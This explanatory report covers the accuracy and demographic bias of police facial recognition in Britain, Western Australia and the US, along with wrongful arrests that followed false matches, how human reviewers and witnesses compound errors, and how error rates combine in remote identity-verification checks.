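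False matches in these searches put people in the gallery at risk, because the person in the probe is unknown and a false match sends police to somebody else. Most wrong candidates belong to the same group as the person in the probe, so each group's risk also depends on the mix of people in the probes. NPL calculated who would appear first on the candidate list, at a threshold of 0.70, if the probes had the same mix of people as recent arrests. The shares of arrests below are calculated from the arrest numbers in NPL's report.

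| Group | Share of arrests | Share of wrong first candidates |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

NPL concludes that the mix of probes can affect the candidates more than the algorithm's bias does. White men are the largest group of wrong candidates here, but Black women's share of wrong candidates is about nine times their share of arrests, and the algorithm causes that difference.

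These numbers would change again with the real gallery, because NPL's had equal numbers of each group. A database of 19 million images with the same mix as arrests would have about 13 million images of white men and 190,000 of Black women. White men would have many more possible lookalikes than they did in the test, so their FPIR would rise by a much larger factor than Black women's. The published figures show that the algorithm performs differently across groups, but we can't use them to work out how large the differences are in the full database.

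### The threshold that police raised and then lowered

Documents described in Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* show that police chiefs learned of NPL's findings of bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. But the share of searches that returned possible matches fell from 56% to 14%, and the council reversed the change the following month after forces complained.

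The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test gives a figure of 25,000 searches a month. At that volume, the change would cut the number returning possible matches from 14,000 to 3,500. The police argued that this damaged their work, saying, according to the documents, that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit". An investigator with a poor still image and no other leads might prefer weak candidates to none.

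But a possible match isn't an identification, and the two percentages don't show how many of the lost results led to the right person, which one would need to know to judge the decision. In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 increased the share of enrolled people missed from 1.0% to 8.1%. The loss could be much greater with poor CCTV stills, because their genuine matches score lower.

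Pete Fussey, who once reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. He also argued that wrong matches waste police time. The Home Office responds that trained staff check every candidate and look for other evidence before acting. These checks may catch many errors, but they don't change who appears on the lists.

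By November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though nobody knows how many people they had questioned after a false match. The APCC, which represents police and crime commissioners, called the bias concerning. DIGIT reports that the APCC thought the lack of known harm was "more by luck than design".

The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, says in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it learned of the problem only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. Wilding and Boffey report that Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false positives among women and differences between racial groups.

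The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. According to the Home Office's summary, when the person searched for is enrolled, the algorithm at the police setting finds them in over 99% of searches. In NPL's results, the miss rate is below 1% only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large.

### The replacement algorithm

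The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from IDEMIA for a new national service. The National Physical Laboratory repeated the test on this algorithm, with the same volunteers and a gallery of about the same size (*Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office*, 2025). This time, the lowest score for a genuine pair was 3981 and the highest for a stranger was 3051, so any threshold between them gave no errors for any group.

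The differences between groups were also smaller at thresholds where errors did occur. When the new algorithm's overall FPIR was 2.0%, the rate was 3.8% for Black women and 1.1% for white women. The old algorithm's rates for these groups were 9.9% and 0.1% when its overall rate was 2.7%. At a very high threshold, where the new algorithm missed 5% of enrolled people overall, it missed 9.8% of Black women and 5.7% of white women.

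A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias". That is true at some settings, but at others NPL found significant differences by age in false results, and by sex and ethnicity in how often the algorithm missed people.

We can roughly estimate whether the gap between 3051 and 3981 would remain in the full database. In the test, each rise of about 145 points halved the FPIR. A gallery about 106 times as large would require between six and seven more halvings, so a threshold of around 3300, still well below 3981, would give an FPIR of 1%. However, twins and close lookalikes tend not to follow this kind of trend, and CCTV stills would lower the scores of genuine pairs. The volunteers included one pair of identical twins, who scored as high against each other as genuine pairs did, and NPL left these comparisons out of the FPIR.

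As of December 2025, the Home Office planned to test the new algorithm in operation early in 2026. It had also asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces were handling the bias, and expected the inspection to begin by the end of March. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the IDEMIA test says that evidence from NPL and others will guide the settings, and that police can consider changing them nationally as a matter of operational policy. Police could therefore face the same choice again if a strict threshold returns too few leads.

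### A small watchlist in Western Australia

A live search uses a far smaller gallery. Western Australia's police tested live face recognition from marked vehicles between June and October 2026, using software from the Japanese company NEC. Biometric Update's *Western Australia’s LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation* reports that the watchlist held around 4,000 people.

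Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia* reports that after three months the cameras had scanned 905,117 faces and the system had raised 209 alerts, eight of them wrong. The Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* gives the final figures.

| | Faces scanned | Alerts | Wrong alerts | Share of faces | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
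| First three months | 905,117 | 209 | 8 | 0.0009% | 3.8% |
| Whole trial | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |

Like the Metropolitan Police, the force publishes its error rate as a share of faces scanned, not of alerts. The share of alerts that were wrong is uncertain because there were only nine errors, and it could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4% to 5.9%.

The small watchlist explains much of the difference between the Australian trial and Britain's national database. If the watchlist held one image for each of its 4,000 people, the trial made about 5.5 billion comparisons, and its nine false alerts correspond to an FMR of about 1 in 600 million. The same FMR with 19 million images would give an FPIR of about 3%. At 25,000 searches a month, British police make about 475 billion comparisons monthly, some 86 times as many as the Australian trial made in more than four months.

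The base rate, meaning the share of listed people in the crowd, also matters. At the Perth Royal Show, the system scanned 223,749 faces and raised 15 alerts. If false alerts were as common there as in the trial as a whole, one or two of the 15 alerts, or about 10%, would have been wrong.

UA.News' *Western Australia Police scanned 1.38 million faces in trial* reports that officers spoke to every wrongly flagged person but arrested none of them. It also cites Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia, who argues that the system's accuracy should also depend on how many of the 122 arrests lead to convictions. But convictions don't measure how accurately the software identifies people, because a court can acquit someone it identified correctly. More seriously, the published results don't show how many listed people passed the cameras unnoticed, or whether false alerts were more common in some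 groups.

### Corsight's live system

Essex Police had even fewer false alerts with software from Corsight. Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* reports that the force had scanned 383,356 faces by February 2025 and received 61 alerts, one of which was wrong. The watchlists for the 38 deployments had 1,322 identities in total. Even so, the force later paused its deployments because of possible accuracy and bias risks, according to Biometric Update.

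The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested a current version with recorded video. In 2022 the same 401 volunteers had walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff, about ten times each, among crowds totalling roughly 132,000 people. NPL ran the recordings against a watchlist of 180,000 images, far larger than any in live use, to produce enough errors to count. It divided the FPIR by 10 and by 100 to estimate the rate for smaller lists, which is valid under the formula when the rate is low.

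| Threshold | Listed people missed | FPIR, 180,000 images | Estimate for 18,000 | Estimate for 1,800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 6.2% | 1.20% | 1 in 830 | 1 in 8,300 |
| 50 | 8.3% | 0.52% | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 19,000 |
| 55 | 10.7% | 0.17% | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 57,000 |
| 60 | 13.3% | 0.05% | 1 in 20,000 | under 1 in 100,000 |

Conditions on the day affected how many people the system missed slightly more than ethnicity and sex did. At a threshold of 55, which police have used in some deployments, the system missed 16% of listed volunteers on one day in Oxford Street and 7% on another day at Piccadilly Circus.

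NPL judged the system equitable at a threshold of 55 because the differences between groups weren't statistically significant. But the system produced only seven false alerts at that setting, and they involved three people. The group averages imply that five of the seven were for one Black woman, whom the system flagged on about half of her walks. White volunteers had no false alerts. Three people are too few to establish or rule out a bias at this threshold.

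At a threshold of 50, the difference was significant. The FPIR for Black women was 2.67% with the full list and about 1 in 375 with a list of 18,000 images. The College of Policing, which issues guidance to forces in England and Wales, suggests keeping the rate below 1 in 1,000 in most operations, so NPL judged the system not equitable with the 18,000-image list. With 1,800 images, the estimated rate fell to about 1 in 3,700, and NPL judged the same software equitable at the same threshold.

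## How a false match becomes a wrong decision about a person

After a search of old footage, a reviewer compares the candidates with the probe and may pass one name to an investigator as a lead. The investigator may show that person's photograph to a witness, then use the witness's answer to ask a judge for an arrest warrant. These steps, which police describe as checks on the software, would be good checks if each one added new information. But the search returned the candidate because he looks like the offender, so a reviewer or witness who notices the same resemblance adds little new information.

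An investigator who searches a vehicle register for red vans learns nothing from finding that the van is red. To learn whether it is the right van, he needs evidence that wasn't part of the search, such as where the van was that night.

### Sixty wrong leads from 1,000 searches

Suppose police run 1,000 searches (the figures are invented). In 600 searches the offender is in the gallery, and the system finds the offender in 570 and returns nobody in the other 30. In the remaining 400 the offender isn't in the gallery, and half of these searches return a lookalike. The reviewer keeps 90% of the right candidates and 30% of the wrong ones.

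| | Right person | Wrong person | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the search | 570 | 200 | 26% |
| Leads after review | 513 | 60 | 10.5% |

Although the reviewer rejects most of the lookalikes, about one lead in ten still points to an innocent person. That share depends heavily on how many offenders are enrolled, which police usually don't know. If 300 of the 1,000 were enrolled and nothing else changed, 29% of the leads would be wrong. If the search had no threshold and always returned someone, about one lead in five would be wrong even with 600 enrolled.

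### How well people compare unfamiliar faces

The reviewer in the example may be better than many real ones. The average person makes mistakes on 10% to 30% of pairs in standard tests with unfamiliar faces, according to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*. In *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), Australian passport officers compared photo cards with the people carrying them and accepted 14% of the cards that showed someone else. Some officers were very accurate, but their accuracy was unrelated to their training or years of service.

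Reviewing a candidate list is harder than judging a random pair of faces, because software has already picked out the faces that are easiest to confuse. White, Dunn and colleagues tested this with real passport photographs in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015). For each applicant, Cognitec software chose the eight most similar faces from a database of more than a million. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-scoring face with an older photograph of the applicant. Students had to pick out the applicant or say that the applicant wasn't in the list.

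The 36 students included in the results were right on 45.1% of lists for adults and 39.0% of those for children. Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50%. The adults' photographs were taken nearly ten years apart on average, which made the task difficult, but police searches also use old custody photographs.

A second experiment compared 48 untrained people with 24 passport officers who check such lists as part of their work, and found no difference between them. Seven specialist examiners, who compare faces in detail when staff suspect fraud, scored 20 percentage points higher. However, seven people are a small sample, and the passport office may have selected them for their talent as well as training them. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) gives an average error rate of around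 30% for professional examiners on simulated searches. It also cites a US government report that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it.

Some police forces use super-recognisers, people who are naturally good at recognising faces, but *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement* warns that researchers haven't agreed on how to identify them or established how much better they are than average.

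### How a displayed result shifts judgement

A reviewer also knows that a computer suggested the face, and several experiments have measured how this affects the reviewer's judgment. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) gave 376 volunteers 12 difficult pairs of faces to compare on paper, and excluded 33 who failed a simple check using celebrity faces. Some volunteers saw no labels, while others saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people", supposedly by a computer or by another person. For each pair, half of the volunteers who saw labels were given one label and half the opposite, so the labels carried no information about the correct answer.

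| What volunteers saw | Different people judged the same | Same person judged the same |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The labels changed how much resemblance volunteers required before saying "same", much as an owner changes a matcher's threshold, but didn't make them measurably worse at telling faces apart. Labels from a computer and labels from a person had the same effect. If reviewers of the 200 lookalikes in the invented example behaved like these volunteers, they would keep 50 if the label said "same person" and 34 if it said "different people".

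The earlier study *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) also found in three experiments that wrong onscreen labels made people less accurate.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, recorded each person's answer before and after they saw the computer's. The 129 participants judged whether 78 pairs of photographs showed the same person, and knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% alone to 78.9% with its help, still below the 92.3% they would have reached by always following it. On the six pairs that the system got wrong, participants switched from a right answer to its wrong one in 138 of 774 decisions, or 18%. They did so in a third of cases when their first answer had been a guess, and in 7% when they had been certain. The photographs disappeared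 before the advice appeared, so participants could not look at them again, whereas a police reviewer can.

Poor images probably make people defer more to the algorithm. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* found that when masks hid part of the face, people relied more on the algorithm's answer and were less accurate, but felt just as confident. A blurred still also hides much of the face, though the experiment didn't test blur.

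How the system presents its result also affects people's judgments. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) showed participants the answers of a system that was right on every test pair, yet no participant got every pair right. Participants were about equally accurate whether they saw a similarity score or only "match" or "no match". When they saw only the label, they leaned towards answering "match" and were overconfident on difficult pairs.

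Stewart and Kukucka's experiment came closest to a police search. They showed 149 people a picture of a real suspect and pictures of three presumably innocent lookalikes from the internet. In one task, each candidate had a randomly assigned score of 98, 90 or 84. Participants rated the candidate with 98 as looking most like the suspect, but were no more likely to choose him as the offender. In the other task, randomly assigned biographical details did affect the choice. Of those who chose someone, 51% chose the man said to have committed similar crimes, 26% the man said to have been in prison at the time, and 23% the man said to be a former coastguard.

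The two tasks used faces of different races, and most participants were white, so the experiment can't show that biographies affect choices more than scores do. Perhaps most important for police work, 74% of participants chose an innocent man in the first task and 57% in the second, even though they could answer "none of them", which was always correct.

### Why a photo lineup adds little

In a photo lineup, police show a witness the suspect's picture among pictures of other people, called fillers, whom they know to be innocent. A witness who picks a filler has made an error, but police won't arrest the filler. *Does visual attention to diagnostic facial features predict eyewitness identification accuracy?* explains that choosing an innocent suspect is far more dangerous, because police already suspect that person. Good fillers protect an innocent suspect by drawing some mistaken choices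 away from him. Mistaken witnesses contributed to 70% of more than 375 wrongful convictions that DNA evidence exposed in the United States, according to *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data*.

Lineup fillers give much less protection to an innocent candidate who looks like the offender. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents several wrongly arrested people, argues in a lawsuit quoted in Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* that police choose fillers who resemble the candidate, not the offender. Recommended practice is to choose fillers who fit the witness's description. With either method, the candidate may look more like the offender than the fillers do, because software may have picked him from millions of faces for that likeness. Even an honest witness with a good memory may therefore choose him.

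The effect is easiest to calculate in odds. Before the lineup, the odds that a lead in the invented example is right are 513 to 60, or 8.55 to 1. If the witness picks the suspect, the new odds are

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{picked, if the offender})}{P(\text{picked, if innocent})}$$

Suppose witnesses pick the real offender 60% of the time and an innocent suspect with an ordinary resemblance to the offender 5% of the time. The fraction is 12, and the odds rise to about 103 to 1. But if witnesses pick an innocent close lookalike 40% of the time, the fraction is only 1.5 and the odds rise to about 13 to 1. The next table gives the share of picked suspects who are innocent.

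| Witnesses who pick the suspect | If innocent suspects look ordinary | If innocent suspects are lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
| None asked | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| One | 1.0% | 7.2% |
| Two | 0.08% | 4.9% |

A detective who treats two witnesses' identifications as ordinary evidence will think that fewer than 1 suspect in 1,000 is innocent, when the calculation for lookalikes gives about 1 in 20. Even that is too low, because it assumes that the witnesses choose independently. If one witness mistakes a lookalike for the offender, the likeness is probably close enough to mislead the other. If witnesses pick a lookalike as often as they pick the offender, the lineup adds no evidence against the suspect.

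### Angela Lipps and the photograph on a fake card

In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and false documents to take money from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo ran a face search on the photograph from one of her fake identity cards, according to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*. Clearview AI's software returned a social-media picture of Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee who says she had never been to North Dakota.

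Fargo's detectives received the lead and wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched with the banks' surveillance pictures. In FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*, Dave Zibolski, the police chief at the time, concedes that the person pictured on a fake card isn't necessarily the person using it. So even a correct match to the photo on the card would not have shown who was in the bank.

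Detective Lucas Heck obtained a warrant, and US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July 2025 while she was looking after a neighbour's children. She faced eight felony charges. Her lawyer in North Dakota then asked for her bank records, which showed that she was buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, according to Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 December but can charge her again.

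Reports of how long Lipps was in jail range from four months to six, and one Biometric Update article gives four, five and six. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* gives dates of arrest and dismissal that are 163 days apart, a little over five months. Lipps says she spent 108 of those days in a Tennessee jail, which may explain the reports of four months. Gulf News and SocialMag's *Une grand-mère détenue six mois suite à une erreur de reconnaissance faciale* report that part of her time in Tennessee also involved probation violations in an unrelated matter. The mistaken warrant led to her arrest, but it may not account for every day she spent in jail.

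Lipps is suing the city and Heck for $10 million. Her main claim, according to *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026), is that police treated the search result as sufficient grounds for arrest without corroborating it. She says Heck didn't check her travel or finances and ignored visible differences, including her neck tattoo, which the woman in the footage didn't have. She also says that police in West Fargo, a few miles away, had already declined to seek charges on the same lead because nothing supported it.

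The city and Heck deny that he presented the match as a positive identification or failed to investigate further. They say investigators also used other methods, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. But they acknowledge that Fargo police had no written policy on face recognition and no in-house training in its use. No court has yet decided between the two accounts.

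### Jalil Richardson and the "85 percent match"

Police in Jacksonville, Florida, did more checking than Fargo's police but still arrested the wrong man. On 2 April 2025 a man paid $30,000 for a car in a supermarket car park, then learned it was stolen when he tried to register it. Atlanta Black Star's *'I Lost Everything'* (2026) reports from court documents that police had surveillance video and a copy of the fake Georgia identity card the seller had given the buyer. An officer ran a face search, which returned Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, about 400 miles away.

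Action News Jax's *JSO* gives the sheriff's office's account of what followed. The buyer picked Richardson from a photo lineup. The buyer's brother, who had been at the sale, picked Richardson from another lineup at a separate time. A judge signed a warrant. After the arrest, a second judge held a hearing at which Richardson had a lawyer and the buyer identified him again. That judge also found sufficient grounds for the arrest.

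Both witnesses chose a face that the software had selected for its likeness to the seller, and the two judges relied largely on those choices, so the four people did not provide four independent checks. The buyer's second identification, at the hearing, added very little because he had already picked out Richardson's photograph once.

The sheriff's office points out that each brother had spent about 30 minutes with the seller. This counts in the witnesses' favour, since they had seen far more of him than a passer-by would have. A good memory helps a witness reject an ordinary stranger, but it helps less with a close lookalike. Richardson also says the other men in the lineup looked nothing like him. If he is right, the lineup was unfair even by ordinary standards.

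The "85 percent" score probably made the evidence sound stronger than it was. Richardson's wife says that an officer gave the score as the reason for the charge, according to Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him*. Prosecutors say that the match and the two witnesses together gave them grounds for arrest, according to Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case*. The sheriff's office calls the score "a probability rating of how similar the patterns are", but like any similarity score, it doesn't mean an 85% chance that Richardson was the seller. The same office had earlier obtained a "93% match" for Robert Dillon in a child-luring case, and prosecutors dropped that case too.

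Richardson spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and then 53 in Florida, by Reason's count. His lawyer produced timesheets showing that Richardson was at work in Charlotte when the seller was in Jacksonville, and prosecutors dropped the case more than a year after the sale. He says that by then he had lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children. The timesheets were the first evidence in the published accounts that didn't depend on his appearance. A call to his employer before the arrest might have uncovered them.

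A match can also lead police to discount good evidence. Dillon told police he had been more than 300 miles away, but CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports that police used the match as their key evidence against his alibi. They should have treated the alibi as evidence against the match, since most innocent people are somewhere else at the time of a crime and software sometimes returns lookalikes.

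### At least 16 known arrests

Reason reported in June 2026 that the ACLU knew of at least 15 people, including Richardson and Dillon, whom US police had arrested since 2019 after false matches. By late September the number was at least 16, according to Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research group, quoted in Attack of the Fanboy.

These counts can't give an error rate, because nobody has published how many searches US police run, how many produce a lead, or how many of those leads end in an arrest. They are also incomplete. Kimberlee Williams spent six months in jail after her arrest in Oklahoma in 2021, but the ACLU added her as the fourteenth known case only in April 2026, according to Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*. An ACLU lawyer says that police sometimes deliberately leave face recognition out of their notes, so the person they arrest may never learn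 it was used.

The known cases are probably also unusual. Lipps, Richardson, Dillon and Williams all lived hundreds of miles from the crime, and most of them could support an alibi. An innocent man who lives two streets away and was at home alone would find it much harder to prove the match was false, and might plead guilty to a lesser charge.

It isn't always clear whether face recognition software caused a wrongful arrest. Police in Minnesota held Kylese Perryman for five days in 2021 over a carjacking and robberies that he hadn't committed. Minnesota Lawyer's *ACLU files suit over detention following faulty identification* (2023) reports that the county blamed the software, but also said its analysts had found the images too unclear to continue the search. A detective had separately compared the photographs by eye, so he may have made the false identification.

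### The police case for using leads

Police say a match is only a lead. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, said that if an officer offered him a face recognition match as grounds for an arrest, he "would probably kick you out of my office". Clearview AI also requires its customers to acknowledge that its results aren't definitive.

Police have good reasons to want such leads. In the invented example, 513 of the 573 leads are right, and in many of those cases police might otherwise have had no name. When the National Physical Laboratory tested Britain's national police algorithm with good photographs, the algorithm nearly always ranked the right person first if that person was enrolled. Eurasia Review reports that the British government credits live face recognition with helping the Metropolitan Police make 962 arrests in the year to September 2025.

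The 962 arrests are weaker evidence for searches of old footage, because a live system looks for people police have already named. The figure also doesn't show how many of them police would have found anyway. For searches that try to identify an unknown person, a useful measure would be the share of leads later confirmed by evidence other than the face, but the police figures don't include it.

A mistaken live alert is also easier to correct than a mistaken match from old footage. An officer who stops someone wants to know whether this is the person on the watchlist, and an identity card or fingerprint can often settle that within minutes, though the innocent person has still had to submit to a police stop. After a search of old footage, checking an identity card doesn't establish whether the suspect is the person who was recorded. It could confirm Richardson's name, but not whether he had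 sold the car.

The sheriff's rule didn't protect him, because the officers met it by obtaining more evidence of the same kind as the match. Calling a match "only a lead" describes how strong it is, but doesn't specify what kind of evidence officers should look for next.

### Rules that require independent evidence

Detroit has a more specific rule. Its police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a false match, and he sued. According to an opinion article in Eurasia Review, the 2024 settlement bars detectives from holding a lineup based on a face recognition lead alone. They also can't seek a warrant based only on the lead and a witness's choice of the suspect in the resulting lineup. They must document reliable, independent evidence, and a supervisor must review it.

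On the published facts, this rule would have stopped the Jacksonville case before the first lineup. It would also have required Fargo's police to show what linked Lipps to the fraud apart from her face. The article's test is to remove the software's suggestion from the file and see what evidence still connects the person to the crime. The published accounts of Richardson's case describe no such evidence.

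Independent evidence can be far more informative than a lineup. Suppose investigators can find phone records, payments or stolen goods that connect 70% of the real offenders to the crime, and misleading evidence of this kind against 5% of the innocent people. If police pursued only leads supported by such evidence, 359 correct leads and 3 wrong ones would remain of the 573, so fewer than 1% would be wrong. Another 154 correct leads would go no further unless investigators found something else. Police could reasonably object to losing them, but without the rule they can't tell those 154 offenders from the 60 innocent people.

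Detectives could still satisfy the rule with weak evidence, such as a previous conviction. A conviction is independent of the search, but many innocent people in a gallery of custody photographs have one, and Stewart and Kukucka's experiment suggests that it would also make the match look more convincing. A supervisor who sees the match first may favour it, as the detective did. A defence lawyer can't enforce the rule if nobody discloses the search.

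Other places regulate different steps. Under Western Australia's police policy, a live alert alone doesn't give officers grounds to arrest anyone or use other police powers. The EU's AI Act bars decisions with adverse legal effects if they are based solely on the output of a live police system, but this provision doesn't cover searches of old footage. North Dakota had no law on police use of AI when Biometric Update reported on Lipps in March 2026. Fargo's police have since stopped accepting leads from West Fargo's system and added supervision of their own.

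Changes to the review could remove some wrong leads earlier. Stewart and Kukucka recommend hiding scores and biographies until the reviewer records a decision, shuffling the candidates, and having a second person check the result without knowing the first person's answer. They also suggest adding faces of people who can't have committed the crime, such as people who died before it happened, to show how often a reviewer picks someone innocent. A careful reviewer could still accept a very close lookalike, so investigators would also need evidence that doesn't come from the face.

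## What tests of the whole system show, and how errors combine

Automated identity checks can fail together, just as one resemblance can mislead both a reviewer and a witness. When a bank opens accounts online, its software typically checks that the applicant's identity document is genuine, compares a selfie with the photograph on the document, and looks for signs of a presentation attack. The separate error rates of these checks aren't enough to work out how often an impostor passes all of them, or how often an honest applicant fails at least one.

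### Stored images, volunteers and real use

A technology test runs software on a fixed set of stored images. In a scenario test, volunteers use a system in a simulated version of its real setting. An operational test measures a system that is already in service.

| Kind of test | What it can show about attacks | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Miss rates of many products on exactly the same attacks | Whether a challenge or the capture app would have stopped the attack |
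| Scenario | How often known attacks get past working software on real phones | How attackers with other methods or more time would do |
| Operational | Which attacks criminals try, among those that staff discover | How many attacks succeed unnoticed |

Testers can easily reuse stored images to compare many products, as Ngan and colleagues did with 82 detectors. However, developers may have trained their software on public image collections. Howard, Plesh and colleagues warn in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (2026) that this makes the software look better than it would on new images, so testers of commercial products need new or secret ones.

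In a scenario test, staff know which presentations are attacks, so they can count the ones the system misses. A bank doesn't have this information about its real applicants. If it discovers four frauds among last year's new accounts, it knows only that at least four impostors got through. It also can't be sure how many of the applicants it rejected were honest. Sending known attacks through the live service would help it estimate how many impostors it misses.

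Scenario and operational tests can overlap. For *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024), Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues worked with the US General Services Administration (GSA) to test five commercial products on 3,991 people. The participants used their own phones in their own surroundings, as real applicants would, but they weren't applying for anything. Fatima and colleagues call this a scenario test, while Howard and colleagues call it operational.

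### When an attack has to pass two checks

Suppose a detector misses 5% of attacks and a matcher accepts 60% of attacks as the target (the figures are invented). If the two failures are independent, 0.05 × 0.60 = 3% of attacks pass both checks. The general rule is

$$P(\text{passes both}) = P(\text{detector misses}) \times P(\text{matcher accepts, if the detector missed})$$

If the detector misses 5% of attacks and the matcher accepts 60% of all attacks, multiplying the two rates gives 3%, or 60 successes in 2,000 attacks. But the second rate should cover only the attacks that the detector missed. If those are the best fakes, such as the most lifelike masks, the matcher might accept 95% of them. Then 4.75% of attacks would pass both checks, or 95 in 2,000.

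The link can also help the defender. A detector might mainly miss blurred pictures, because blur hides the grain of a print. Blur also hides the target's features, so the matcher might accept only 20% of the missed pictures, and 1% of attacks would pass both checks. With these two error rates, the combined rate can be anywhere from 0% to 5%. To measure it, testers have to run the same attacks through both checks and count those that pass both, which Fitzsimmons and Czajka didn't do with their reflected faces.

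### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can often try again. *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) points out that attackers in online identity checks work in private, where repeated attempts are cheap. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For five attempts at 3%, this is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%.

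Attempts with the same mask against the same account are unlikely to be independent. If 3% of masks always worked and the rest never did, five attempts with one mask would succeed no more often than one attempt. With the reflected faces, for example, the matcher buffalo_l accepted 7.26% of frames at an FMR of 1%, and each video had about 85 sampled frames. If the frames had been independent, at least one would have passed in 99.8% of the videos, but this happened in only 27%. Neighbouring frames are more alike than separate attempts, so assuming independence may be less misleading for an attacker who changes something between attempts.

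A limit of five attempts per account doesn't stop someone from trying once on each of 100 accounts. If each attempt has a 3% chance of success, the attacker can expect three successes, and has a 95% chance of at least one if the attempts are independent. To stop this, the service would have to notice that the attempts came from the same person or device.

### The cost to genuine users

Each extra check also gives honest people another chance to fail. If three independent checks each wrongly reject 1% of them, the share who fail at least one is

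$$1-0.99^3 \approx 3\%$$

If the same people fail all three, the total is only 1%, but those people may never get through.

In the GSA study, the best of five products rejected 10.5% of genuine users, three rejected between 14.3% and 15.8%, and the worst rejected 53.1%. Three independent checks that each wrongly rejected only 3.6% of users would be enough to produce the 10.5% rate. Fatima and colleagues counted rejections from any cause, including failure to capture a usable picture, so their results don't show which check was responsible. One product rejected Black participants, and people with darker skin, significantly more often than its average. The researchers also excluded people who gave up before trying all five products, so the real rates may be higher.

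A product could have scored perfectly in this study by accepting everybody. The testers therefore mixed in known fraudulent applications to check that vendors hadn't tuned their products to favour genuine users. They did not publish how many of these each product accepted.

### Dim rooms and loose thresholds

Howard and colleagues measured how much lighting and the capture app affect false alarms. In September 2024, 634 paid volunteers took selfies on up to three phone models. In some sessions, staff guided them under office lighting or in near darkness. In others, an app in a well-lit room took the picture automatically. Nine commercial passive detectors, which their vendors had set to flag about 1% of genuine users, then classified the pictures.

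The table shows four of the nine detectors. Each percentage is the share of genuine users flagged on the phone where that detector did worst.

| Detector | Office light | Automatic capture | Near darkness |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 44% | 24% | 31% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| D | 0% | 21% | 7% |
| G | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Detectors below 3% on every phone | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

In near darkness, detector C flagged 66% of users on an iPhone 14 but 4% on a Galaxy S22. A buyer who tested it on only one phone could conclude that it flags most users or very few, depending on the phone. The researchers' statistical model estimates that a typical detector flags 1.4% of genuine users in office light, 2.8% with automatic capture and 5.4% in near darkness. The automatic sessions also had warmer light from a different direction, so automatic capture may not explain the whole increase from 1.4% to 2.8%.

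The study included no attacks, so detector G's low error rates don't show that it was secure.

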